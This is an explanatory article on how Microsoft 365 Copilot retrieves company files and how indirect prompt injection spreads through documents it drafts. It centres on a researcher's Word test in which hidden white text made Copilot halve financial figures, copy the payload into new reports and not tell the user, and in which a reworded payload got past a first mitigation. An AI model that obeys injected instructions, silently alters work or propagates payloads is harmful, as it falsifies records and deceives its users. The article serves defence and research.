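# Why workplace AI assistants trust internal documents, and how injected instructions spread through them

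## How a workplace assistant finds, reads and writes company files

A workplace AI assistant is a program that answers questions and drafts documents using an organisation's own files, emails and chats. An employee types a request in ordinary language, and the program searches these sources for relevant material. It passes what it finds to a large language model (the kind of system that powers ChatGPT) and shows the model's response in the employee's word processor or email program. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, is a prominent example.

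Organisations store many documents written by outsiders, such as suppliers' quotes, contracts, CVs and forwarded emails. An outsider can put an instruction to the assistant in one of these documents, and the assistant may follow it even though no employee asked it to. Because the assistant also writes files, the instruction can end up in a new document that bears an employee's name. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published a test in which a hidden line in a Word file caused an assistant to alter a report and copy the line into the result. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* describes the test.

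The underlying design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a store of documents and puts the passages it finds into the language model's input before the model answers. This lets the model use documents that weren't in its training data, without being retrained. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, describe RAG as a widely adopted pattern for chatbots, which companies now use for customer support, information retrieval and decision support. Microsoft uses it in Copilot Chat and the Office applications. Patton (2026), in *A closer look at Work IQ*, a post on Microsoft's blog, also lists the company's sales and customer-service software, and an interface that lets other developers build assistants on the same foundation.

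In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot licences, or seats, among 450 million commercial subscribers to Microsoft 365, about one in thirty (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). By the end of July the number had passed 30 million, according to the company's quarterly results (Law, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*). Microsoft gave no new total in October, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that daily users had grown by nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). The number of daily users can't be worked out from growth rates alone, and some paid seats may sit idle, so 30 million is best read as the number of people who could be using Copilot.

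### From a request to a draft

Suppose Ben, an analyst at a manufacturing firm, opens Word and, without attaching any files, asks Copilot to "draft the quarterly report from our recent files".

Microsoft 365 had already indexed the firm's content before Ben typed. According to Microsoft's documentation on semantic indexing, the index matches keywords and also turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. A search for "quarterly results" can therefore find a file about third-quarter revenue even if the two share no words. One part of the index covers the firm's whole tenant, its separate area within Microsoft's cloud service. It includes the text of Word documents, presentations, PDFs, web pages and notebooks on SharePoint, which holds shared company folders. A second part is Ben's alone and covers his mailbox and the documents he writes,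 comments on or shares. Administrators can exclude a SharePoint site, but they can't switch semantic indexing off. They can also use connectors to add data from non-Microsoft systems.

The next step is a permission check, which relies on the same access controls as the rest of Microsoft 365. Microsoft writes in its description of Copilot's architecture, "Data access is always scoped to the signed‑in user's permissions." If Ben can't open the directors' salary file himself, Copilot can't fetch it for him.

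An analyst at a large firm may be allowed to open many thousands of files, far more than a model can usefully read for one report, so the system ranks them. It uses keyword matches, closeness in meaning, and what Microsoft calls personalization and social matching, which are signals about Ben and the people he works with. Patton describes the result of the semantic search as "a bounded set of relevant candidates". These signals all measure relevance, so a supplier's note on third-quarter revenue can match a request on that subject as closely as a note from the finance department. The social signals might even help the supplier's file if one of Ben's close colleagues saved it, though Microsoft does not publish the weights.

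Ben can skip the attachments because of Work IQ, Microsoft's name for the layer that connects a person's emails, files, chats, meetings and contacts, and supplies Copilot with whatever seems relevant to the task. It is on by default for people with the paid add-on licence, according to Microsoft's help page on the sources Copilot uses. A button in the Copilot app turns it off, which leaves Copilot with attached files, the public web and the user's profile and preferences. On the same page, Microsoft suggests a milder measure, adding a particular file and telling Copilot to use only that file. With Work IQ on, Ben specifies his sources only as "our recent files", and he may learn which ones Copilot picked only if he checks the citations afterwards. This matters for security because the hostile file in Måløy's test could enter Copilot's working material either when a person attached it or when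 Work IQ selected it, according to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*.

Software extracts the text from the chosen files before passing it to the model. In Word, this step discards colour and font size, according to The Next Web. The model therefore receives white text on a white page as ordinary text, even though Ben can't see it on screen.

Copilot now combines Microsoft's system instructions, Ben's request and the retrieved passages into the context window, which is the text a model reads for one answer. Ben's request is eight words long, while the passages may run to many pages. The model, which may come from OpenAI or Anthropic, uses this text to write a draft. Copilot consults the index once more for what Microsoft calls post-processing, then sends the draft to Word. Ben reads it, changes a few sentences and saves it in the finance team's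 folder.

### The draft becomes a source

Ben's report is now in the finance team's SharePoint folder, which the index covers. Microsoft's indexing rules are based on file type, location and permission. The documentation doesn't discuss documents that Copilot drafted, so it is a fairly safe inference that the report enters the index on the same terms as one Ben had typed himself.

Microsoft indexes new documents daily when they are on a SharePoint site that two or more people can open under the site's general access rules. If Ben saves a new file there on Monday, a colleague's Copilot could be using it by Tuesday. Microsoft indexes changes to an already indexed document immediately, so if he pastes the draft into an existing shared report, there may be almost no delay. A private draft is less widely available. Even if Ben shares it through a link that works for everyone in the company, Microsoft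 adds it only to the personal indexes of the people who follow the link, not to the company-wide index.

Three months later, somebody asks for the next quarterly report. Ben's document has the right subject, vocabulary and people attached to it, so it is likely to rank near the top, and its contents go into a new context window. This can cause trouble even without an attacker. If Copilot misread a figure in the first draft and Ben missed the mistake, the second draft can repeat it, this time with a company report as its source. A conventional search engine also indexes new files, but it only lists them for a person to read, while Copilot uses them to write new documents that it can draw on for later ones.

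### Instructions inside the source text

An attacker can exploit this arrangement through indirect prompt injection, which means placing an instruction, called the payload, in content the assistant will read so that the model follows it although the user never gave it. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Unlike in direct prompt injection, where the attacker types into the chat box, the attacker never touches the assistant and may have no account with the company. In a July 2025 post on its defences, Microsoft lists web pages, emails, shared documents and the output of software tools as possible routes. Even a plain text file can carry the payload. Microsoft also says the technique is among the most widely used in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

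Prompt injection works because software converts everything in a model's context window into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model processes them as one sequence. The system instructions, Ben's request and a paragraph from a supplier's PDF all arrive in the same form. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Simon Willison, the programmer who introduced the term "prompt injection", compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, but a language model has no separate input for data.

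Developers do mark the boundaries inside the sequence. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it so that it looks different from everything else in the window. The system instructions then tell the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Other researchers have trained models to give some sources priority over others. These measures help, but a marker is also text, and models only learn a tendency to respect it in training; nothing enforces it. Microsoft therefore classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out, and calls the reliable detection of indirect prompt injection an open research problem.

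Even with better markers, an injected instruction can be hard to tell from legitimate content, because retrieved text is there to influence the answer and some of it looks just like an instruction. The finance folder might hold a style guide that requires every report to give revenue in thousands of euros and name its sources in a footnote, and Ben would want Copilot to follow it. A payload can be phrased the same way and ask for something equally dull. The two differ in who wrote them and with what authority, which the wording may not reveal.

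Ahmed and colleagues tested a combination of defences that screens the user's input, ranks the sources in the context window by authority and audits the output. They used 5,080 harmless and hostile samples and three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71.4 to 11.3 percent, and the system wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of harmless cases. All three models are old and newer ones may resist better, so the exact rates are a poor guide to Copilot today. Still, some attacks succeeded against a purpose-built defence, and Ahmed and colleagues assume that the attacker can try as often as he likes.

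The danger for Ben's firm comes from combining this with the index. A carrier is any file, message or memory entry that contains a payload, whoever made it. If the supplier's PDF is a carrier and its payload includes an instruction for the model to copy the payload into its output, Ben's report can become a carrier too. Deleting the PDF would then leave the payload in the report.

### Permission to read and influence over the wording

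Computer security distinguishes confidentiality, which concerns who may read information, from integrity, which concerns whether its content can be relied on and who could have influenced it. The permission check in Ben's request protects confidentiality. It confirms that Ben may open a file but doesn't establish who wrote its contents.

Suppose a supplier emails a price forecast and Ben's colleague Carla saves it in the finance folder. Ben belongs to the finance team, so Copilot may retrieve the forecast for him. The permission check correctly establishes that Ben may read the file, but it doesn't establish anything about the supplier who wrote it.

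Permissions control editing as well as reading, which partly protects the integrity of files. The supplier, for example, can't log in and change Carla's spreadsheets. But editing permissions apply to the person who saves a file, regardless of who wrote the text in it. Carla can save text she didn't write and may not have read closely, and if some of it is white on a white page, she wouldn't see it even if she did read closely.

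In its 2025 post, Microsoft recommends fine-grained access controls as a deterministic measure, one that holds whatever the model does. These controls protect confidentiality, because a payload can't extract the salary file through Ben's Copilot if Ben's Copilot can't reach it. But they don't prevent a false number in a report if Ben had permission to open the source file and draft the report. Microsoft divides the harms of indirect prompt injection into data exfiltration, where the user's data reaches the attacker, and unintended actions, such as sending phishing messages to colleagues or running an attacker's commands. A revenue figure that changes during drafting doesn't fit neatly into either category, since no data leaves the company and Copilot takes only the action Ben requested.

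## The Word test in which a hidden instruction copied itself into new reports

In Måløy's test, Copilot for Word halved the figures in a financial report during an ordinary drafting task and copied the hidden instruction into the report. When Måløy used that report as the source for another one, Copilot did both again, although the attacker's file was no longer among the sources.

Måløy, who has a doctorate in applied machine learning, published the test in *Context Collapse, Part 3* on his blog, En Klype Salt, on 28 July 2026. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un worm AI può propagarsi attraverso i documenti Word*, he uses "context collapse" to mean that a model loses track of which text in its context window came from more trustworthy sources and which came from less trustworthy ones. The first two parts of the series dealt with Copilot's memory and with Outlook. The third adds a self-copying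 instruction, a payload that also tells the model to reproduce the payload in its output.

Måløy acknowledges an earlier research worm, Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants. He describes his own test as one of the first public demonstrations of this kind of spread through documents in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, notes that white-on-white text is an old trick that some people now use in job applications. He says he had not seen hidden text designed to copy itself before.

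### From a market analysis to two quarterly reports

In the scenario Måløy describes, an employee is preparing a financial report and downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts. Attackers have compromised the site, and the analysis contains a payload. For the test, Måløy wrote a fake market analysis and put the payload at the end in white, eight-point text.

Word discards this formatting before the model reads the text, so the model receives the words without any sign that somebody tried to hide them. A person who found a white paragraph on a white page would wonder who had hidden it and why.

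The payload had two parts, according to The Hacker News, a security news site: an instruction to alter the document, and an instruction to copy the payload into the new document and hide it there. The second was presented as a requirement for source tracking and readability, and resembled a rule from a company style guide. Copilot halved every financial figure, added the full payload to the report in white, eight-point text, and did not tell the user about either change.

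Halving every figure in a report can be hard to spot. Suppose Ben's firm had revenue of €40 million, costs of €30 million and a profit of €10 million. The altered report would show €20 million, €15 million and €5 million. Profit would still equal revenue minus costs, and the profit margin would still be 25 percent, so Ben could check all the arithmetic without finding an error. To catch the change, he would have to remember the real figures or go back to the source.

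Måløy next had Copilot draft a second-quarter report, attaching only the infected first-quarter report and not the market analysis. Copilot halved the figures in the new draft and appended the payload again. Each step in which an assistant reads one carrier and produces another is called a hop. The second hop matters more than the first for a company's defences, because removing the market analysis would no longer have stopped the payload from spreading.

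Måløy also showed that Work IQ can bring a carrier into a draft even if nobody attaches it. He had Copilot search for sources in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for a person's work files. Copilot found the market analysis outside the folder that contained the other sources and included it in the draft. Keeping approved sources in a separate folder therefore gave no protection by itself. Work IQ had to select the analysis as relevant, so an attacker must write about a subject the victim is likely to report on. This limits the attack, but a market analysis would suit many financial reports. According to Microsoft, Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, and in this case one carrier among several sources was enough.

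### The 144 days before publication

Måløy reported the behaviour on 6 March to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports from outsiders. He supplied the payloads, videos and steps to reproduce the attack, and told Microsoft that he would publish after 90 days. The team acknowledged the report three days later. Måløy says Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and began working on a mitigation.

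That mitigation went live on 3 April with Edit with Copilot, a new version of the drafting and editing feature in Word. On 9 April, Måløy verified that it blocked his original payload, but he got past it the same day with a reworded one that had a new task, manipulating financial figures. The halved figures, the best-known detail of the test, therefore seem to date from this second round. He reported the new payload separately, and Microsoft opened a second case on 10 April.

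The 90 days ran out in early June. On 8 June, at Microsoft's request, Måløy moved publication to 15 July. On 14 July Microsoft deployed its second mitigation, upgrading the model underneath Copilot to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, then the newest model available. He then offered Microsoft two more weeks to attempt another fix, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. On 28 July he reproduced the whole chain again with every available mitigation active, and published.

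The test of 15 July shows a weakness in GPT-5.6, not in the model that Microsoft had installed the day before, but it is still good evidence against relying on upgrades. If better models alone were removing this weakness, the newer of the two should have resisted at least as well as the older one.

Researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish. Måløy didn't because, he argues, organisations can't take precautions against a risk they don't know about, and keeping quiet would have given them no extra protection. He described how the class of attack works but withheld the exact payload. This makes an attacker's job harder, but his timeline suggests that the protection is limited. He had a working replacement within six days of the first mitigation and within one day of the second. A newcomer would presumably need longer, since Måløy had months of practice with this system.

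### What Microsoft fixed

TechRadar quotes Microsoft's statement to The Register, a technology news site: "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." Måløy had written that the vulnerability class "remains exploitable at the time of publication". The two statements appear to conflict.

Microsoft and Måløy can both be right because they judge success differently. Each of Microsoft's two cases began with a particular payload that Måløy had submitted, and Microsoft stopped those payloads from working. jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he credits the company with several fixes that made the attack harder and says he couldn't just reuse his old payloads afterwards. But he considers the problem unsolved as long as any payload can make Copilot alter a document and copy the payload into it, and he kept finding payloads that did.

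With a conventional software bug, the two tests often give the same answer. If a program crashes on file names longer than 255 characters, a programmer can add a length check that works for every long name, whatever letters it contains. Payloads have no equivalent of length to check, because they work through their meaning, which a writer can express in endless ways. IlSoftware.it mentions paraphrases, metaphors, translations and deliberately ambiguous text, any of which might pass a filter that looks for key words. A fix may well stop some wordings that nobody has submitted yet, but it is hard to know how many.

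The narrow reading of "the findings" is generous to Microsoft, however. Måløy's original report described the wider class as well as a payload, and on his evidence Microsoft had not addressed the class. Microsoft is more careful in the rest of its statement. It describes safeguards that block malicious instructions at several points and says it is continually strengthening them, but it doesn't claim that the attack has become impossible. It also asks customers to review AI-generated content before using or sharing it. Måløy's account is more useful to a firm deciding whether to let Copilot draw on outside documents, since an attacker has no reason to stick to payloads that Microsoft has already seen.

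Firms might also have missed the problem. The Hacker News searched three public databases and found no separate Microsoft advisory for the Word problem and no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security teams use to track what needs attention. Måløy's Outlook finding did receive a CVE, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. With an entry for Word, security teams would have known there was something to look into, even without a complete fix.

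All of this describes Copilot as it stood on 28 July. Later comments by Willison on 29 July and jmason.ie on 17 August rely on Måløy's result and add no new tests. Microsoft changed Copilot's defences twice while Måløy was working on it, so the July payload may no longer work, but that alone would be little evidence about whether other attacks of this kind do. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a related change from the end of August, a preview control, off by default, that lets administrators stop Copilot from using outside emails as source material. The market analysis in Måløy's scenario came from a website, so a control on emails would not have kept it out.

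### Whether a model can inspect text that influences it

Måløy doesn't think that better versions of the same fixes will solve the problem, because a model has to read a passage to decide whether it is hostile. Reading the passage brings it into the context window, where it affects everything the model produces next, including that decision.

He compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. Having a second model check the text first doesn't solve the problem, because the second model also has to read the text. A third could check the second, and so on, which The Next Web quotes him as calling "LLMs all the way down". He doesn't expect much from a small, simple detector either. According to iTnews, he thinks anything that can recognise a sophisticated attack must be roughly as capable as the model it protects. A large model might follow an instruction that a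 small detector doesn't understand, such as one written in a rare language or spread over several innocent-looking sentences.

The argument starts from the fact that language models don't separate instructions from data. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also calls this their fundamental security weakness. A model might therefore treat anything it reads as an instruction, including the text it is inspecting.

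But influence comes in degrees. A fraud investigator reads scam letters, and they influence her only in that she reaches a verdict on each one. Many models likewise read a payload and classify it correctly much of the time. The layered defence that Ahmed and colleagues tested stopped most but not all attacks. Måløy's argument is a reason to think the share that gets through is unlikely to reach zero and stay there, but it doesn't rule out making that share small.

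Security researchers do run untrusted programs, but on isolated machines where the programs can do little damage. A checking model can be restricted in a similar way, so that all it can do is label a passage hostile or harmless. A payload that fools this model hasn't yet changed any report, and the same text must still work on the model that writes the draft. Fooling two differently trained models is harder than fooling one. The isolated model can still mislabel a passage, though, and an attacker with his own Copilot licence can keep testing payloads until one fools both models.

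Måløy's claim about capability looks too strong if it covers every possible check, because some checks don't involve understanding the text. Before Word discards the formatting, a simple program could compare the colour of each passage with the colour of the page and withhold any text a reader couldn't see. The payload's wording would not affect this check, which would probably have stopped the market analysis in the demonstration. Another program could compare the figures in a draft with those in its sources and flag any that don't match, but it would raise many false alarms because reports legitimately contain totals and averages that appear in no source. An attacker could still evade the first check by writing the payload in ordinary black text, and the second by changing a conclusion instead of a number.

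Microsoft has accepted part of Måløy's argument in another setting. In a June post about AI memory, it wrote that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that deterministic systems, rather than instructions to a model, should control access to memory. For Copilot, it also relies on classifiers, programs that try to recognise hostile instructions, but it says these may not be available in every Copilot scenario. According to IlSoftware.it, Måløy concludes that any application that puts outsiders' content into a context window must assume that an injection will sometimes succeed.

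### How far the demonstration goes

The result comes from one researcher. There is some support beyond his word for the first payload, since Microsoft received his videos and instructions and, according to his timeline, confirmed the behaviour. Microsoft also didn't dispute any of it in its public statement. The researcher did the 15 and 28 July reproductions himself, and the claim about the whole class depends on them.

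It is also unclear how reliably the attack works. The Hacker News, TechRadar, iTnews and Gridinsoft all describe the test in some detail, but none gives the number of trials or a success rate. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

The copying rate makes a large difference to how far a payload would spread. Suppose each infected report serves as a source for two later drafts. If the payload copies itself 80 percent of the time, each infected report produces 1.6 new ones on average and the number grows. At 30 percent it produces 0.6, and the chain will usually die out after a few hops, though it will still have falsified at least one document. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published real copying rates for Copilot's users or data on how often they reuse a report.

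Måløy calls the payload a worm, but what he demonstrated is less active than a conventional computer worm, which sends itself across a network and runs on each machine it reaches. An infected Word file can't send itself anywhere and executes no code. As Gridinsoft stresses, the test didn't show any effect from receiving, previewing, opening or sharing the file. Each hop to a new document requires somebody to start a drafting or editing task in Copilot with an infected file among the sources, so the payload would spread only as fast as a firm reuses its documents. For quarterly reports, that might mean one hop every three months. A template or a set of standard project figures could spread it much faster.

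The disclosure reports no attacks on real organisations, but such an attack would be difficult to notice. It installs nothing, so a malware scan of the file can come back clean. The victim sees a report with some wrong numbers, which have many more likely explanations, including an ordinary mistake by Copilot.

### Why reviewing documents by hand is difficult

According to Måløy, customers cannot fully address the problem themselves. To reduce their exposure, he advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot, to review attached documents before they start, and to review whatever Copilot has written or edited before they reuse or share it. Microsoft gives similar advice. These precautions are sensible, but employees who try to follow them will soon have difficulty.

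Reviewing attachments doesn't help when Work IQ chooses the sources, because Ben doesn't know which files to check until the draft exists. By then, the assistant may already have followed an instruction hidden in one of them.

Even if Ben knows which file to check, he won't see white text by reading it on the screen. Word's Document Inspector looks for hidden data, but Microsoft says it misses white-on-white text, as Gridinsoft reports. The inspector can flag text with the Hidden font effect, a setting that tells Word not to display certain words. White text doesn't use that setting, because Word displays it normally in a colour that can't be seen against the page. A clean result may therefore leave Ben more confident than he should be.

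Some methods work better. Gridinsoft recommends making a copy of the document, then either selecting all the text and setting its colour to automatic or exporting it as plain text. The plain-text export is more informative because it is closer to what the model receives. IlSoftware.it suggests also checking headers, footers and text boxes, and looking for very small type. These checks are easy for one file, but few people will do them every time for a draft with 20 sources, so a firm that takes the risk seriously would do better to automate them.

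A search for hidden text may also give ambiguous results. Templates, accessibility features, redactions and formatting mistakes can all leave text that readers don't see, and a firm that treated each instance as an attack would soon tire of the alarms. A payload that passes for an editorial guideline doesn't even have to be invisible. IlSoftware.it warns that searching only for white text teaches people to recognise the demonstrated attack but leaves them vulnerable to others of the same kind.

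Copilot made two separate changes, so the report needs two separate checks. Ben might correct the revenue but save the report with the payload still at the bottom, or delete the payload but leave the halved figures in place. Gridinsoft recommends comparing names, dates, totals and conclusions with the originals, since a fluent report can still contain wrong numbers. IlSoftware.it recommends having a second person approve important documents, and advises against asking the same assistant to check its own draft, since the payload could influence the check as well.

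The Next Web remarks that checking everything the assistant touches is not far from doing the work yourself. That is an exaggeration for a casual summary but close to the truth for a financial report, because looking up each figure in the original is much of the work that Ben wanted to hand over. One way to reduce the burden is to check outside material carefully once, before it enters the shared folders. IlSoftware.it proposes that someone extract and verify the information in an outside document, then put only the verified information into the working document that Copilot uses. This would keep out even a payload written in ordinary black text, as long as the person copies only the facts.

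If a firm discovers a carrier after Copilot has used it, Gridinsoft advises it to stop sharing the file and everything Copilot produced from it, and to restore an earlier, clean version instead of deleting the suspicious line. The firm should also record the request, sources and user behind each document, and search for other files that drew on the infected one. The search is the hardest step, because after one or two rounds of copying the original file is no longer among the sources and each new carrier comes from a colleague's account. For this reason, Måløy has proposed that generated documents include a record of their sources.

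## Why a file made inside the company is trusted

Suppose Ben doesn't notice the changes in his report, and three months later Carla asks Copilot to draft the second-quarter report from it. Ben's report contains a hidden payload and gives revenue as €20 million instead of the true €40 million. The false figure does harm if Copilot or Carla accepts it, and the payload does harm if Copilot obeys it. People call both of these "trust", but one can happen without the other. Text has credibility if a model or a reader accepts its claims as true, and authority if a model follows it as an instruction.

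A company can want its assistant to believe internal files without wanting it to follow every instruction in them. The firm's audited accounts should have a lot of credibility but no authority. Ben wants Copilot to use the numbers in them, but it shouldn't follow any instructions they contain. The style guide in the finance folder should shape every report, even though it contains no facts about revenue.

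In the Word test, Copilot first followed the payload in a market analysis from outside the company, so the payload didn't need an internal origin to work. This counts against the idea that the payload gains authority by moving into Ben's report because Copilot trusts company files more than outside ones. Another explanation is that the model treats all retrieved text much alike, while the filters, administrators and colleagues around it check internal files less strictly. The evidence supports this fairly well for authority but is more mixed for credibility, because what models can read about a source does affect their responses.

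### Why a model can mistake a document for a request

On En Klype Salt, Måløy writes that Copilot may interpret the hidden instructions "as part of the user's request". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates how a model could make this mistake. Developers divide the context window into roles, such as system, user and tool, and use tags to mark where each begins and ends. The tool role holds material from outside the conversation, such as web pages, which the model should use as information but never follow as instructions. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify who is speaking mostly from the style of the text, and much less from the tags.

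They tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. To train the probes, they wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags, so the probes could learn only how the tags affected the model. They then tried the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probes gave the model's reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning. This fell only to 83 percent when the researchers removed all the tags, and was 85 percent again when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which were wrong for the reasoning. They found the same pattern in other models when they put text that sounded like a user's inside tool tags, a setup closer to a payload in a retrieved file.

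The confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also changed the style directly. They wrote attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, then rephrased them to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument the same. The rephrasing reduced the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

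If this account is right, a payload should have about as much authority in Ben's report as in the market analysis, because it copies its own wording and so keeps its style. However, the experiments compared roles, not internal files with external ones. The models attacked in them (the gpt-oss models, o4-mini and the GPT-5 family) are also older than GPT-5.6, on which Måløy reproduced the Word attack.

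Developers try to fix the problem by training models to rank instructions by source, usually with the system instructions first, then the user's, then any in tool output. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for this training. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests the result in 2,688 scenarios, 1,824 of which set the user's wishes against something in a tool's output. A model that handled all of them correctly would be a real improvement for Ben, because it would ignore the payload in any retrieved file. But this ranking gives Ben's report and a supplier's PDF the same rank, since both arrive through a search. The style guide gets that rank too, even though Ben wants Copilot to follow it.

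A company would need more levels than that. It might rank its written policies above a colleague's report, and the report above anything from a supplier. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 leading models on longer rankings like this, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7 percent of the cases right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4 percent. OpenAI had reported over 99 percent for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as keeping the system instructions secret from a user. The models and tests differ, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much, and models released since the spring may do better. Still, the results suggest that a high score on two levels is a poor guide to how a model would handle a company's real hierarchy.

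### When a stated source makes a claim more believable

A claim's source does affect whether a model accepts it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer correctly. They added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied only its supposed source. Attributing the sentence to an expert or an authoritative reference work changed the models' answers far more often than presenting it as the user's own opinion. The models also followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher.

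One of the most persuasive sources was a lookup tool that the model had called itself. This closely resembles retrieval, in which Copilot searches the index and gets Ben's report back. The effect seems to come mostly from the answer being a lookup result, because most models shifted nearly as far when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. A false figure could therefore gain credibility just by turning up in a search of company files, and a supplier's file in the same results might gain as much.

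The wording of a claim also affects how much weight a model gives it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how far a piece of information moved a model's estimate of a related hypothesis. When "learned" was changed to "someone said", the estimate moved less, and it moved in the wrong direction more often. A drafting assistant can easily make the opposite change. If the market analysis contains the sentence "one supplier expects steel prices to fall", and the assistant shortens this to "steel prices will fall" in Ben's report, the next model to read the report gets a rumour stated as fact. Ordinary summarising can cause this without any attacker.

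In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which source language models favour when two retrieved sources disagree. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, products and organisations, so that models could not settle the question from their training. They attributed each fact to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account. Of the 13 open-weight models tested (models anyone can download and run), 11 preferred facts from government agencies and newspapers to facts from private people and social media accounts. All 13 preferred a fact with any named source to one without.

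Repetition overturned these preferences. When the same social media account appeared twice with the same claim, all 13 models chose that claim over the government agency's, although the repetition added no evidence. Telling the models to weigh the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent.

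This result is worrying for the finance folder. By the third quarter, the false €20 million might appear in Ben's report and again in Carla's as the figure for the earlier quarter, while the correct €40 million might appear only in the accounts. If Copilot retrieved all three documents, two of them would give the false figure, and both would come from named colleagues. But Schuster and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models than Copilot does, and had them pick one of two answers without reasoning, so Copilot may well handle the conflict better.

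None of the four source types in that study is a company's own file, and an expert or a textbook isn't a close substitute for Ben. A firm would most like to know whether the same report influences a model more when it carries the finance team's name than when it carries a supplier's. An experiment could hold the text fixed, swap the label, and count separately how often the model repeats the false figure and how often it obeys the payload. Måløy's test comes close, but it shows only that the outside file and the internal one both worked, not whether one worked more often.

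Making models more sceptical in general would also make them less likely to accept information from reliable sources. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, half of the suggestions were correct and the models had started with the wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted the same suggestions from a reliable source far less often, at 27 percent against 98 percent. Instructions meant to reduce deference to the user lowered both rates. Ben doesn't want an assistant that doubts the audited accounts as much as a stranger's PDF. To be sceptical of the right files, the model needs information about where they came from, and much of that information is lost before it starts to write.

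### How the infected report loses its origin

When Ben's firm first gets the market analysis, someone could still find out which website it came from, who downloaded it and when. The permission check doesn't use this information, but it doesn't destroy it either. When Carla's Copilot later requests Ben's report, the check has even less information to use. The report's owner is now Ben and its location is the finance folder, which are both accurate, but neither identifies the website.

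At the next step, ranking, an outside payload may have a disadvantage that it loses after one hop. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier experiments avoided the problem of getting hostile text retrieved. Some placed it directly in the context window, and others had the user ask for the latest email, which was the hostile one. Chang and colleagues tested 100 ordinary queries on each of 11 public document collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each query, they planted one hostile passage and checked whether it ranked in the top five results.

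The search never retrieved an injected instruction by itself in any of the collections. It matched texts by meaning, and an order to ignore other sources isn't about the subject of anyone's question. The researchers then put a short string of machine-chosen words in front of the instruction to make it match the query more closely. With at most ten of these words, the passage ranked in the top five nearly every time in seven of the collections. Longer strings usually worked in the harder ones.

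The payload in Måløy's test needed no such trick, because it sat at the end of a market analysis on a relevant subject. Ben's report is even more likely to be retrieved, because it is the previous one in the series. Chang and colleagues found that planted text did worst where many genuine documents closely matched the query. In one large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document's similarity to the query averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A firm with ten years of quarterly reports therefore has some protection against a stray PDF from a supplier, but much less when one of those reports carries the payload.

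These experiments covered only search by meaning. Microsoft's index also matches keywords, and Chang and colleagues did not test their method against systems that combine the two or that rank the results a second time. Their success rates probably don't transfer to Copilot, but a document on the right subject should still have an advantage.

Ben's report might also rank higher because Copilot wrote most of it. In 2023, Dai and colleagues reported that search models tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four search models, but noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of real queries paired with relevant passages. So they compared models before and after this training.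 On a set of scientific abstracts, Contriever, a search model from Meta, scored +19.9 before the training and −25.5 after it, where a positive score means that human text tended to rank higher. Other models without the training ranked either human or machine text higher, depending on the documents.

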